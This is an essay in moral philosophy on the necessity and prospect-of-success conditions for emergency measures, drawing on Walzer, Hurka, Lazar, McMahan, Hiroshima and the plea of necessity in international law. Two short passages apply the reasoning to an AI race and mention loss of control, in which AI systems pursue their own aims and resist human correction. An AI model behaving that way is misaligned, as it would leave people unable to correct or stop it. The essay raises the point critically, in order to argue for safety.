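# Necessity and Prospect of Success as Limits on Emergency Measures

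## The two conditions and where they come from

Just war theory is the body of moral thought on when states may go to war and how they may fight. Its defenders disagree both with pacifists, who think no war can be morally justified, and with realists, who doubt that moral judgement applies to war at all. The tradition goes back at least to Augustine in the fourth century. Academic interest in it revived after the American political philosopher Michael Walzer published *Just and Unjust Wars* in 1977, as O'Driscoll (2019) recounts in *Nobody wins the victory taboo in just war theory*.

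Two requirements from the just war tradition apply to any government that wants to do something terrible to prevent something worse. The necessity condition requires that no less harmful option would avert the danger well enough. The prospect-of-success condition requires that the measure have a reasonable chance of averting it. Both belong to the ordinary rules for going to war. Walzer's doctrine of supreme emergency, under which a community facing destruction may break even the rule against killing civilians, also depends on them.

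### The criteria of a just war

Walzer wrote that people judge every war twice, once by the state's reasons for fighting and once by the means it uses. A state with an excellent reason to fight can still fight criminally. The rules on resorting to war are called *jus ad bellum*, and the rules on conduct within war are called *jus in bello*. Seth Lazar's survey *War*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the usual criteria under each heading. The last column of the table marks the criteria that depend on consequences.

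| Part | Criterion | Requirement | Turns on consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jus ad bellum* | Just cause | The war is an attempt to avert the right kind of injury | No |
| | Legitimate authority | The body that wages the war has the authority to do so | No |
| | Right intention | That body pursues the just cause and does not use it as a pretext | No |
| | Last resort | No less harmful way of achieving the just cause exists | Yes |
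| | Reasonable prospect of success | The war is likely enough to achieve its aims | Yes |
| | Proportionality | The good the war achieves outweighs the harm it causes | Yes |
| *Jus in bello* | Discrimination | Soldiers intentionally attack only military objectives | No |
| | Proportionality | Foreseen but unintended harm is not excessive for the military advantage | Yes |
| | Necessity | Soldiers use the least harmful means feasible | Yes |

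*The Ethics of War. Part II* (Begby, Reichberg and Syse, 2012) lists the same six criteria for going to war but only proportionality and discrimination for conduct within it. Last resort is the necessity condition applied to the decision to go to war.

*Just-War Theories* (Childress, 1978) derives these tests from the idea of a prima facie duty, which always counts but can sometimes be overridden by a weightier one. War overrides the duty not to injure or kill. Anyone who overrides such a duty has to show that the competing duty is serious, that there was no way to avoid overriding the first, that doing so has a reasonable hope of achieving its end, and that the likely good is in balance with the likely evil. This reasoning also applies outside war, and Childress finds similar tests in writing on civil disobedience and economic boycotts, and in the work of Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German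 theologian whom the Nazis executed for his part in the plot to kill Hitler. Bonhoeffer's guidelines for killing a tyrant included last resort, minimal force and reasonable assurance that the attempt would succeed.

Theorists disagree about how strictly the criteria bind. Begby and colleagues report the common view that a war must satisfy every one of them. Lazar argues that only necessity and proportionality are strict requirements, because a war that fails another criterion might still be the least awful option available. The chance of success then counts as part of those two judgements rather than as a separate test. It is still useful in practice to ask about it separately, because a government can rule out every alternative to a measure without establishing that the measure itself would work.

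### Where hope of success entered the tradition

The prospect-of-success condition was a late addition to just war theory. In *Question 40* of the second part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas required a sovereign's authority, a just cause and a right intention for a war to be just, but not a chance of winning. Cardinal Cajetan, who died in 1534, added a moral certainty that the just side would win, which is far more than later writers ask. Political Theology's *The Ethics of a Just Protracted War* traces the condition to two Spanish theologians of the same period, Francisco de Vitoria and Francisco Suárez. They worried that a war begun justly could become long, vengeful and futile, and so offend against charity. It is less certain when the condition joined the standard list. An article at Religion & Liberty Online groups it with last resort and overall proportionality as modern additions,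 and cites the scholar James Turner Johnson for the view that their timing is unclear.

Paragraph 2309 of the Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* gives a compact modern statement of the tests. It sets four conditions for defence by military force, all of which must hold at once. The damage the aggressor inflicts must be "lasting, grave, and certain"; all other means of ending it must have proved "impractical or ineffective"; "there must be serious prospects of success"; and fighting must not cause worse evils than the one it is meant to remove. The paragraph leaves the judgement to those responsible for the common good, who in practice are the people who want to act.

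*Likelihood of Success, the Science of War, and the False Security of a Technical Principle*, a 2024 article, recommends abandoning the prospect-of-success condition, partly because nobody knows enough about what decides wars to estimate the odds and partly because a scientific-sounding test may distort moral reasoning. O'Driscoll complains that people who use the condition never define success. Childress keeps the condition but loosens it. He argues that it applies less strictly to defensive wars and that success can include more than victory. In his view, a people facing certain defeat may resist to preserve its self-respect or bear witness to its values.

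These points weigh less once the question moves from going to war to breaking the rules of war. Success then means averting the particular danger that the government cites. A nation may sacrifice its own soldiers for a gesture, but it is hard to see how a gesture could justify sacrificing someone else's children. Forecasting is still difficult, which calls for modesty about the numbers. Childress would hold decision makers only to what they could and should have foreseen. Such a judgement is evidence-relative, meaning that it depends on what a reasonable person could have known at the time and not on how things turned out.

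### Noncombatant immunity and supreme emergency

Noncombatant immunity, the rule against deliberately attacking civilians, is the core of the *jus in bello* requirement of discrimination. Under the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Aquinas, an attack on a military target can still be permissible if the attacker foresees civilian deaths but does not intend them. Walzer thought this too lenient ("simply not to intend the death of civilians is too easy") and wanted armies to take positive steps to spare civilians, even at some risk to their own soldiers.

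How firmly the rule of civilian immunity holds depends on its justification. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, sets out two accounts. Consequentialists, who judge acts or rules by their results, value immunity because it reduces the killing, so they have trouble explaining why anyone should respect it when breaking it would reduce the killing further. Others ground it in rights, arguing that civilians have done nothing to forfeit their right not to be killed. This makes the rule much stronger, but raises the question of whether anything could be important enough to override it. Walzer holds the rights view and answers this question in chapter 16 of *Just and Unjust Wars*.

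Michael Walzer took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and gave it two criteria. The danger must be imminent, and it must be "of an unusual and horrifying kind", such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. His model is Nazi rule over Europe.

Neither criterion is enough alone. Every army about to lose faces a close danger, but most defeats bring only lost territory, reparations or humiliated leaders. If closeness were sufficient, civilians would lose their immunity whenever one side began losing badly, which is when they most need it. When a danger is grave but not close, there is still time to try something else. Churchill's own use of the phrase was such a case. In the winter of 1939–40, as the minister in charge of the navy, he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to cut off shipments of Swedish iron ore to Germany. The plan would violate Norway's neutrality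 rather than the immunity of civilians, but the reasoning was the same. Walzer grants that Nazism was already a grave threat. However, the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and the British were seeking a quick victory rather than trying to avoid defeat. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day, and its ore supply remained safe for the rest of the war.

Walzer mainly objects to treating the closeness of a danger as sufficient justification for emergency measures, which he calls the back-to-the-wall argument. His example comes from the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who in 1932 doubted that any treaty against bombing would hold in wartime. Baldwin reasoned that a man with his back to the wall, about to be killed, will use whatever weapon he has, no matter what he has promised.

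Walzer replies that the comparison misdescribes both individuals and states. Individuals do not always attack innocent people to save themselves. We often say that they have a duty to accept the risk, even the risk of death, and we would not say so if it were impossible. A state whose back is to the wall may be facing anything from a border adjustment to the murder of millions, and the metaphor does not distinguish between these. Walzer also points out that the argument shifts between two meanings of "necessary", inevitable and essential. Baldwin predicts that desperate people will inevitably resort to extreme measures, but this psychological claim does not show that the measures are essential for averting anything.

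Walzer admits an awkward gap in his position. A person under attack may fight back against the attacker but may not kill a bystander to survive, and it is unclear why a political community should have a larger right. Walzer suggests that the reason may be arithmetic, since a smaller number would die to save a nation. But that would give large nations a wider licence than small ones, which he doubts. He falls back on the thought that a world in which whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is unbearable in a way that a world containing individual murders is not. He extends the exception to a threat against a single nation, "though not without hesitation and worry".

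### What the emergency leaves unproved

The two criteria describe a situation but do not determine which response to it is justified. Walzer writes that recognising the danger does not permit attacks on the innocent "so long as other means of fighting and winning are available". A government that has shown that it faces a supreme emergency must therefore still defend its overriding measure, the normally forbidden act that it says the emergency requires. It has to show that no less harmful option would do and that the measure has a reasonable chance of averting the disaster. In Primoratz's paraphrase of Walzer, leaders may break the rule only if doing so is the only way they can hope to prevent the catastrophe. "Only way" expresses the necessity condition, and "hope" expresses a rather weak form of the prospect-of-success condition. The doctrine leaves largely open how much hope is enough.

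The closeness of a danger is easily confused with the necessity of a response. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, treats a danger as imminent when it is present and real, and so near that leaders have no alternative left. The absence of alternatives is better kept out of the definition, because an invasion may be a week away while the defenders still have three other plans. Including it invites people to assume necessity when they have to prove it.

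### The main positions on the doctrine

Absolutists reject any exception. The Catechism condemns the indiscriminate destruction of whole cities as "a crime against God and man". Bellamy reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that the exception contradicts the rights on which Walzer bases his theory, weakens the most important restraint on modern war, and rests on a thought experiment about 1940 that misdescribes the history. He also argues that it is bad strategy, since sound strategy directs force at the enemy's military. He would still let leaders in an emergency run greater risks of killing civilians as a side effect of attacks on military targets, so he does not ask them to accept defeat. Opponents answer that an absolute rule could oblige a government to let its people perish. Bellamy replies that better alternatives always exist. If he is right, Walzer's own necessity condition would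 always block the exception, and the two would disagree only in theory.

Walzer holds that leaders in a supreme emergency ought to break the rule, but that they do wrong in breaking it and come away with dirty hands. Nathanson (2010), in *The supreme emergency exception*, objects that this is inconsistent with Walzer's categorical condemnation of terrorism, because the early British raids on German cities fit the definition of terrorism. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends the doctrine as consistent and "tightly cabined". Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, reads Walzer as thinking aloud about what happens when the stakes overwhelm the ordinary restraints, not as proposing an amendment to the laws of war.

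Some writers would narrow the exception. Primoratz finds Walzer's phrase "survival and freedom" too vague and, in a summary of his view for LSE (2013), admits only an imminent threat of extermination or ethnic cleansing of an entire people. The philosopher Brian Orend denies that deliberately killing civilians is ever justified, but holds that terror and duress may excuse leaders who do it, as they might excuse a man who grabs a bystander as a shield. Primoratz answers that committees make these decisions in reasonable calm and would remove anyone acting on animal instinct. His objection seems right about the bombing of Germany, and it matters for anyone applying the tests, because an excuse doesn't help a person decide what to do.

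Consequentialists and realists both push to widen the exception, and neither group needs a supreme emergency to justify overriding immunity. Consequentialists hold that any sufficiently large gain could outweigh immunity, while realists, as Bellamy describes them, let leaders do whatever is necessary for victory.

The same form of argument appears in debates about an AI race, a competition between states or companies to build the most capable AI first. Someone argues that disaster will follow if a rival wins, that the rival is close, and that a country or company must therefore drop a safety constraint (a test, safeguard, delay or limit meant to keep an AI system from causing severe harm). Childress's account explains the resemblance, since here too someone proposes to sacrifice one serious duty, the duty not to expose people to grave danger, for the sake of another. The match is not exact,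 because dropping a test puts people at risk without aiming to kill them. Noncombatant immunity therefore does not carry over directly, and the duty may be easier to outweigh. But Baldwin's mistake is easy to repeat here, because a company about to lose its lead faces imminent defeat whether or not its rival's success would be a disaster for anyone else.

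## Identifying the danger and who is producing it

Anyone who defends an overriding measure first has to say what harm will occur without it, who will suffer it and who will inflict it. A general warning of defeat is too vague, for the reasons Walzer gave against Baldwin. If the decision-makers would inflict the harm themselves, or could prevent it by changing their own policy, they may not be facing an emergency.

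### What a baseline is

The baseline is the situation that would exist without the measure, and the measure's effects are the differences it makes to that situation. *Proportionality and Necessity*, by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, gives the example of a war to remove a brutal dictator. The war will kill 10,000 civilians, but the dictator would kill 100,000 if he stayed in power, so the relevant fact about the war is that it saves 90,000 lives on balance. If the dictator was about to fall anyway and would have killed only 5,000 people first, the same war would cause a net loss of 5,000 lives.

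A baseline is a forecast, so nobody can observe it, and the people who make it are often predicting their own behaviour. A general who says the army will have to invade unless it bombs a city is predicting a decision by his own government, which could decide otherwise.

### Walzer's argument about Hiroshima

Walzer begins with the scientists who urged President Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb. Many of them were European refugees, and they feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 they learned that the Germans had made little progress. Walzer writes that this ended the scientists' own supreme emergency, but the programme continued, and the United States used the bomb against Japan. Albert Einstein said that he would never have lifted a finger if he had known that the Germans would fail.

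The bomb therefore needed a different justification. In August 1945 President Truman said that the United States had used it against people who attacked Pearl Harbor and executed prisoners of war, and that it had done so to shorten the war. Walzer dismisses the first reason because the people of Hiroshima had done nothing to forfeit their rights, then states the second as strongly as he can. Japan had lost the war but would not surrender unconditionally. It had more than two million soldiers available and hoped to make an invasion so bloody that the Americans would negotiate. The Americans had suffered almost 80,000 casualties taking Okinawa, and nearly all of its 120,000 defenders had died. Truman's advisers thought the war might last until late 1946 and cause up to a million more American casualties, with Japanese losses far higher. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, argued that no responsible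 person holding a weapon that might save those lives could have failed to use it.

Walzer grants that Stimson's argument is not outrageous, but he says it differs in form from the case for bombing German cities in 1940. The British could say that if they did not bomb, the Nazis would win the war, impose a tyranny and slaughter their opponents. In Walzer's shorthand, the British argument was "if we don't do x, they will do y", while Stimson's was "if we don't do x, we will do y".

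The American bombing campaign was part of the expected slaughter. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, defended the atomic bombs by arguing that they killed fewer people than continued incendiary raids would have. One incendiary raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had killed an estimated 100,000 people. Walzer asks what supreme emergency had justified those raids. If none had, the United States could have saved the lives Byrnes had in mind by calling them off.

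The rest of the slaughter would have come from an invasion, and the casualty estimates assumed that the United States would accept only unconditional surrender. Walzer defends that demand against Nazi Germany, where it meant refusing to bargain with Nazi leaders and occupying the country until a new regime could take over. He thinks that only a regime like Nazism, which by its nature threatened the existence of whole peoples, could justify such a demand. Japan's rulers were engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion". In his view, the Americans were entitled to defeat them but not to overthrow their state, and had to settle for less if overthrowing it meant killing people on such a scale. He concludes that the Americans "owed the Japanese people an experiment in negotiation", and he calls using the bomb without one a double crime.

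The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had already made the central point in *Mr. Truman's Degree* (1956), which opposed Oxford's plan to give Truman an honorary degree. She agreed that the bombs probably saved a huge number of lives "given the conditions", but those conditions included the Allies' own fixation on unconditional surrender. She also held that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder, so she would have condemned the bombing under any conditions. One can therefore accept the point about who produced the danger without accepting Walzer's exception for supreme emergencies.

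However, Walzer's contrast is slightly too simple. He mentions that fighting would have continued in China and Manchuria, and Anscombe allows that the Japanese might have massacred their prisoners during an invasion. Japan would have been responsible for those deaths. A defender of the bomb could argue that more people died in occupied Asia with each month of delay, which would have the same form as the British argument. But this argument would need its own evidence, including some reason to think a negotiated Japanese withdrawal could not have saved the same people. Stimson and Byrnes, as Walzer quotes them, relied instead on the invasion and the incendiary raids.

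### Would Japan have accepted terms?

Defenders of Truman's decision can reply, with good evidence, that the Japanese leadership would have refused any acceptable terms, so negotiating would have changed nothing. In July 1945 Naotake Sato, the Japanese ambassador in Moscow, told Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo that the best Japan could hope for was unconditional surrender, modified only to keep the imperial house. Togo answered that this was wholly unacceptable. According to the National WWII Museum's *Pretty Little Phrases*, he gave no hint that a promise to preserve the imperial system would help. *Only atom bombs could end WWII* (2000), The Japan Times' review of the historian Richard Frank's book *Downfall*, reports that Frank takes the exchange as proof that the demand for unconditional surrender was not the obstacle to peace. American leaders saw the exchange at the time in intercepted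 Japanese cables, so it counts even on an evidence-relative standard.

The structure of the Japanese government also made a quick settlement unlikely. An inner cabinet of six had to agree unanimously, and Togo was its only civilian, according to American Heritage's *What Were Japanese Thinking*. On 9 August, three days after Hiroshima, the six were still divided. Togo and two others wanted to surrender on the single condition that the imperial system survive, according to an article at History News Network. The war minister and the two chiefs of staff also demanded little or no occupation and Japanese control of disarmament and war crimes trials. The emperor had told Togo on 8 August that the war must end, but Frank, in *To Bear the Unbearable*, considers it very uncertain whether the armed forces would have obeyed him at that point.

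On the other side, Wiley's *The Uncertain Summer of 1945* treats the Allied insistence on unconditional surrender as a real obstacle to peace. Some American officials wanted to change the demand. Declassified records from the National Security Archive (2020) include requests for modified terms from Stimson, who later said that nobody in his position could have failed to use the bomb. According to a book chapter published as The New Rambler's *Hiroshima Nagasaki*, Truman was at first willing to consider other terms, but a vengeful public and hostile members of Congress made any change politically difficult.

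A promise about the emperor alone would probably not have ended the war in July. This damages Walzer's argument less than it may seem to, because Togo was rejecting a suggestion from his own ambassador, not an American offer, and Walzer would have had the Americans offer much more than the emperor's throne. He thought Japan's domestic government was no concern of theirs, though he allowed some restraint on its power to make war. The generals' extra conditions are fairly close to that kind of settlement. So the historical question of whether Japan would have accepted terms leads back to the moral question of which terms the United States was entitled to refuse.

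Truman's defenders can argue that the demand for unconditional surrender was itself justified. Hurka reports a widely held view that the Allies were permitted to disarm Germany and Japan by force once they had reversed their aggression. If so, the United States could reasonably refuse to let the Japanese army supervise its own disarmament, and talks might have broken down over this. Walzer's claim that nobody should have made the demand is therefore open to doubt. But a just aim does not justify every means. If the talks had failed, the United States would have had to choose between fighting on within the rules and accepting a less complete victory. Walzer holds that a faster or more complete victory does not justify overriding the rules.

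An invasion may also not be the right baseline, because historians disagree about what made Japan surrender. *Downfall* and the Japanese historian Asada Sadao hold that Hiroshima mattered more than the Soviet Union's entry into the war, and *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* disputes this. The Soviet attack was coming with or without the bomb. If it would have brought about a surrender by itself, the bomb prevented far fewer deaths than Stimson supposed.

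### Hurka's moralised baseline

Hurka's general rule explains what is wrong with an argument of the form "if we don't do x, we will do y". The rule excludes from the baseline against which a war is judged any alternative in which the nation does something morally wrong. Suppose a nation is considering a war for a trivial cause that would kill 50,000 people, and would otherwise fight a war for no just cause at all that would kill 80,000. Measured against the simplest baseline, which is whatever the nation would otherwise do, the first war saves 30,000 lives. That cannot make it proportionate, because the nation could stay at peace.

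Hurka adds a second correction. Suppose two nations are considering the same war for the same just cause. If they stay at peace, one will spend the money on welfare programmes for the poor and the other on tax breaks for the rich, which do less good but are not forbidden. On the simple view, the more generous nation would find its war harder to justify, because it would give up more good by fighting. Hurka thinks this is wrong, so he compares a war with the least beneficial alternative that is morally permitted, which gives both nations the same baseline.

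When the rule is applied to Hiroshima, the result depends on whether the American demand for unconditional surrender was just. Incendiary raids on cities were wrong unless an emergency justified them, so Byrnes's comparison with them can be excluded immediately. If the demand was unjust, the invasion must be excluded too, and with it nearly all of the lives that the bomb supposedly saved. If the demand was just, a lawfully fought invasion may have been the worst of the permitted options, and it remains the baseline. The bomb would then really have saved lives, but killing civilians to do so would still require a supreme emergency. The bomb would also have to do better than every other permitted option, which is a matter for the necessity condition.

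It is hard to decide whose choices the rule covers. Hurka writes about nations. An American officer in 1945 could not change the country's war aims, so the invasion was as much outside his control as anything Japan did. Truman had more control because he set policy, but he had to answer to Congress and the voters. It seems best to apply the rule to the whole body that claims an emergency. Otherwise any government could claim that its own domestic politics left it no choice, and a company could say the same about its impatient investors.

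### The plea of necessity in international law

International lawyers have worked on the same problem in disputes with far lower stakes. In 2001, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that develops and codifies international law, adopted its articles on state responsibility. Under Article 25, a state can plead necessity to avoid responsibility for breaking an international obligation. The act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed or of the international community. The plea fails if the obligation excludes it or if the state has contributed to the situation.

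The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft with nearly the same conditions in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). That draft also barred the plea for breaches of peremptory norms, from which no state may depart, so it is not a legal version of Walzer's exception. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty in 1977 to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary suspended its share of the work and later abandoned the dam at Nagymaros, pleading a "state of ecological necessity". It feared for the wetlands along the river and the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

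The Court accepted that Hungary's interests were essential but rejected its plea of necessity. Hungary had shown serious uncertainty about the project's effects, but the Court held that merely fearing a possible peril is not enough. A distant peril can count as imminent, but only if it is already established as certain and inevitable. The dangers from the reservoirs were long-term and uncertain, and the two countries had not settled how the power plant would operate.

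The Court came close to making a finding about the baseline when it considered the riverbed. Hungary argued that the Nagymaros dam would erode the riverbed downstream and so damage the wells. But people had been digging building material out of that stretch for years, and the bed had already reached the depth the treaty required before 1980. Much of the harm had therefore happened without the dam. The Court also found that Hungary could have put gravel back into the river or purified the water, at greater cost, and that negotiations already under way might have changed the project.

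Finally, the Court held that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if it had proved that a necessity existed, because it had helped to cause the situation. Hungary had signed the treaty after many scientific studies. It asked to slow the work down in 1983 and to speed it up in 1989, then suspended it three months later.

### Emergencies of one's own making

The bar on contribution rests on the principle that nobody should benefit from their own wrong. *The Impossibility of Noncontribution* (Diamond, 2021) shows that it is much harder to apply than it sounds, using the cases that foreign investors brought against Argentina after its economic crisis around 2001. The International Law Commission's commentary requires a contribution to be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral", and tribunals disagreed about whether Argentina's contribution met that test.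 The *LG&E* tribunal found no serious evidence that Argentina had contributed. The *Urbaser* tribunal accepted that years of policy had made the country vulnerable but saw no causal link to the emergency. The *National Grid* tribunal blamed Argentina for creating "fertile ground" for the crisis, and the *Impregilo* tribunal pointed to its long failure to control public spending. A committee that annulled the *Enron* award noted that, read literally, the rule would bar a state whose contribution was tiny, blameless and unforeseeable.

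Diamond argues that such a rule is almost impossible to satisfy in a pandemic, since nearly every government will have done something to make matters worse. In *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, Lahmann lists this issue among the most important open questions about the plea.

A complete bar on pleading necessity for states that helped produce the danger is easier to defend in court than in a supreme emergency. A state whose legal plea fails usually owes compensation. If the same rule applied to a threatened massacre, people would lose their protection because of what their leaders had done years earlier. British governments of the 1930s arguably helped produce the danger of 1940 by appeasing Hitler, but that can hardly be why the bombing of German cities was wrong, if it was wrong.

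A better question is whether the decision-maker can still undo its contribution to the danger. If it can, undoing it is an available alternative, and the measure fails the ordinary necessity condition. Washington, for example, could have changed its demand on Japan on any day in July 1945. If the contribution can't be undone, the danger is as real as any other, and the earlier fault should affect blame and compensation without settling whether the measure is permissible. The fault should also make everyone more suspicious of the leaders' forecasts, since they have already misjudged the situation once. Only deliberate contribution seems to call for a complete bar, because a government that could benefit from emergencies would have a reason to create them.

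In an AI race, each competitor's speed is part of the danger that the others cite. A company's claim that a reckless rival will otherwise cause a disaster has the same form as the British argument, and it depends on facts about the rival, such as whether China is racing at all. If the rival is hurrying mainly because the company is, the company can still undo part of its contribution to the danger by slowing down or offering an agreement. If the feared disaster is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own aims and people can no longer correct or stop them, the company's own system could cause it as easily as the rival's. The baseline then has to include what the company could do to make its own system safer.

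## Testing whether the measure is necessary

A government that has identified a danger and shown that someone else is producing it must still show that no less harmful option would avert it well enough. A less harmful option almost always exists, but it is usually less likely to work. Anyone applying the necessity condition therefore has to decide how much extra danger the threatened people must accept to spare others harm.

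*Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar 2012) gives the most careful account of how to decide whether a measure is necessary. Lazar starts from a simple definition of necessity in self-defence and corrects it step by step. His examples involve Defender, an Attacker who threatens him without justification, and sometimes a Bystander who is not involved in the threat.

### Whose harm counts, and how much

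On the simple definition, harm is necessary if and only if Defender cannot avert the threat by inflicting less harm on Attacker. If Defender can save his life by breaking Attacker's leg, he may not kill her.

This leaves out everyone except Attacker. Suppose Defender can stop her by shooting her in the arm or in the leg. Both wounds would be equally bad for her, but a shot at the leg might also hit Bystander, so Defender should aim at the arm. To show that necessity, and not just proportionality, can rule out the leg shot, Lazar supposes that Defender is protecting nine other people as well as himself. Risking Bystander's safety to save ten lives might well be proportionate, but it would still be unnecessary, because a shot at the arm would save the same ten.

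The harms also need to be weighted. Suppose shooting at the leg would slightly injure both Attacker and Bystander, and that these injuries together would be smaller than the wound to Attacker's arm. If only total harm mattered, Defender would have to shoot at the leg, which Lazar thinks is clearly wrong. He therefore compares "morally weighted" harm, counting Attacker's injuries for less than Bystander's.

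The weight given to a harm reflects the rights of the person harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains that an attacker is normally liable to defensive harm, meaning he has no right against it in the circumstances. A bystander keeps that right, so anyone who harms her needs a lesser-evil justification. The good achieved must be substantially greater than the harm, and many people think the victim is owed compensation afterwards. Civilians whom a government deliberately attacks in an emergency are in the bystander's position, and their deaths should carry close to the greatest weight of any harm.

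An attacker's injuries still matter morally. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, Jeff McMahan describes a victim who can either kill a culpable attacker or stop him without injuring him but painfully bruise a bystander. McMahan thinks she should bruise the bystander rather than kill the attacker. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, argues that culpable aggressors forfeit certain rights even against unnecessary defence. His argument matters little for overriding measures, since most of their victims have attacked nobody.

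### What the decision-maker could know

Lazar's next correction concerns what Defender knows or has reason to know. In one case, Defender shoots Attacker dead, not knowing, and having no reason to know, that a button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier. Judged by all the facts, the killing was unnecessary. In another case, Defender could shoot Attacker in the head without endangering Bystander, who is beside her, but he throws a grenade instead. By luck, Attacker's body shields Bystander from the whole blast, and Attacker survives. Judged by all the facts, he made the less harmful choice.

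Most people would say the opposite about both cases. Lazar thinks an evidence-relative standard is the useful one for asking whether killing in self-defence or war can ever be justified, though he does not claim that judging by all the facts is a mistake. Whenever Defender can shoot an attacker dead, the same bullet would almost always merely disable her if it hit some exact spot at some exact angle. If necessity depended on all the facts, lethal defence would hardly ever be necessary, which he calls "a very short route to pacifism". He therefore relies on what a reasonable agent would judge with the evidence available to Defender.

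Lazar leaves open what counts as reasonable and when evidence counts as available. For a government, it is also unclear whose evidence should count. Lazar mentions what the best-informed member of the group knows, what an averagely informed member knows, and what all the members know between them, but does not choose. The pooled evidence seems the fairest standard, because otherwise a cabinet could make its measures easier to defend by not reading its own intelligence reports.

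An evidence-relative standard can count against the person who acts. If the evidence leaves real doubt about whether the threat exists, or whether it is unjustified, Lazar gives less weight to averting it and more weight to the harm inflicted. In an extreme case, the uncertainty could rule out force even if the peaceful options were unlikely to work.

### Options with different chances of success

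So far the definition assumes that all the options work equally well. Suppose instead that Defender can shoot Attacker dead, which gives him a 0.9 chance of survival, or disarm her and break one of her ribs, which gives him a 0.5 chance. If both count as ways of averting the threat, then under the definition he has to disarm her, because that does less harm. He would have to do so even if disarming her gave him only a 0.1 chance. This can't be right, since it gives his life almost no weight.

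One repair would be to compare only options with a high enough chance of success, but any such threshold would be arbitrary. Lazar also considers allowing Defender to seek the best chance of survival available without inflicting disproportionate harm. Defender would then have to choose a less harmful option only if it was at least as likely to succeed. Killing a would-be murderer for a 0.9 chance of survival is probably proportionate, so he may shoot under this rule.

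However, suppose that disarming Attacker has a 0.85 chance of success, 0.05 less than shooting her. Defender may then kill her for that extra 0.05, even though he could have broken her rib instead. The result is worse if Attacker would respond to a shooting by using Bystander as a human shield, because even a tiny improvement in Defender's odds would justify the risk to Bystander. If Defender must instead prefer the less harmful of options with a "similar" chance of success, the same problem arises for options just outside the range that counts as similar.

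Lazar therefore gives up on thresholds and compares the options in pairs. On his final definition, a harmful option is necessary if, compared with each less harmful option, the extra reduction in danger to the threatened people justifies the extra weighted harm, on the available evidence. Defender has to ask whether an extra 0.4 chance of living justifies killing Attacker in the first version of the example, and whether an extra 0.05 does in the second. He may also count any injury he would suffer himself, such as a broken arm from disarming her.

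Lazar illustrates the definition by writing each option as a pair of numbers, [harm risked, harm averted], with both already weighted.

| Less harmful option | More harmful option | Extra harm risked | Extra harm averted | Is the more harmful option necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [10, 10] | [11, 10] | 1 | 0 | No |
| [10, 10] | [15, 14] | 5 | 4 | No |

The simple definition rules out [11, 10], which does more harm than [10, 10] for the same result. It allows [15, 14], because no less harmful option averts 14 units. Lazar rejects [15, 14] because it inflicts five more units of harm than [10, 10] to avert four more, so one unit serves no purpose. An option at [15, 15] would pass.

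McMahan reached a similar view independently. He criticises a formula, common in writing on just war, that treats an act as unnecessary only if some alternative has less bad effects and an equal or higher chance of success. In *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, McMahan (2016) imagines soldiers trying to save 100 civilians from murder. They can kill the ten attackers, which has a 99 per cent chance of saving everyone, or use a method that is certain to work and harms no attacker but kills two bystanders. The formula permits the second method because the first is less certain to work. McMahan thinks the second is plainly the worse choice, because it kills two people who are not liable to any harm and saves only one more civilian on average.

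McMahan does not think that sparing bystanders always comes first. In another of his cases, soldiers can either kill one bystander and be certain of saving all 100 civilians, or harm no bystander and have an 80 per cent chance of saving them all. The first method saves twenty more civilians on average, and McMahan accepts that the bystander's death is not unnecessary. He suspects that people misjudge necessity because they assume that the means most likely to succeed must be the necessary one.

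Several options can pass Lazar's test. Defender might have a moderate chance of stopping Attacker by disarming her and a better chance by shooting her. Disarming her passes because it is better than letting her kill him, and shooting her passes if the improved odds justify her death. If both pass, he may choose either. McMahan also allows a victim to choose the gentler option at her own risk, but he suspects that a third party with a duty to defend her may not choose it for her. A government defends other people, so it may have less freedom than an individual victim to accept more risk for the sake of a gentler measure.

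### Whether a necessary measure is always proportionate

Hurka holds that a war can be proportionate without being necessary, or necessary without being proportionate. It may do tolerable harm for the good it achieves but be unnecessary because diplomacy would have achieved the same good. It may also be the only way to achieve some good but do too much harm. He nevertheless regards necessity as a comparative version of proportionality. He judges whether a war is proportionate by subtracting its relevant harms from its relevant benefits, and whether it is necessary by making the same calculation for each alternative and checking that the war has the better result.

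Lazar agrees that a proportionate measure may be unnecessary, but he argues that a necessary measure must be proportionate. In almost every case, one available option is to do nothing, which risks no harm and averts none. Compared with that option, a measure that risks harm *H* and averts harm *A* adds *H* of harm and *A* of benefit. It is necessary only if *H* is no greater than *A*, which is also what makes it proportionate.

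This argument fails when there is no harmless option. Lazar imagines that Attacker is about to break Defender's wrist while Defender's foot rests on a pressure pad. If Defender leaves his foot there, a dart will kill Attacker, and if he lifts it, another dart will put her in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot is necessary because it does less harm, but a year in hospital is out of proportion to a broken wrist. Lazar concludes that Defender should lift his foot as the lesser wrong, but that Defender cannot justify this as self-defence. He adds that any proportionate option restores the link between the two conditions. But his proof works only if that option is less harmful than the measure, since the definition compares a measure only with less harmful alternatives.

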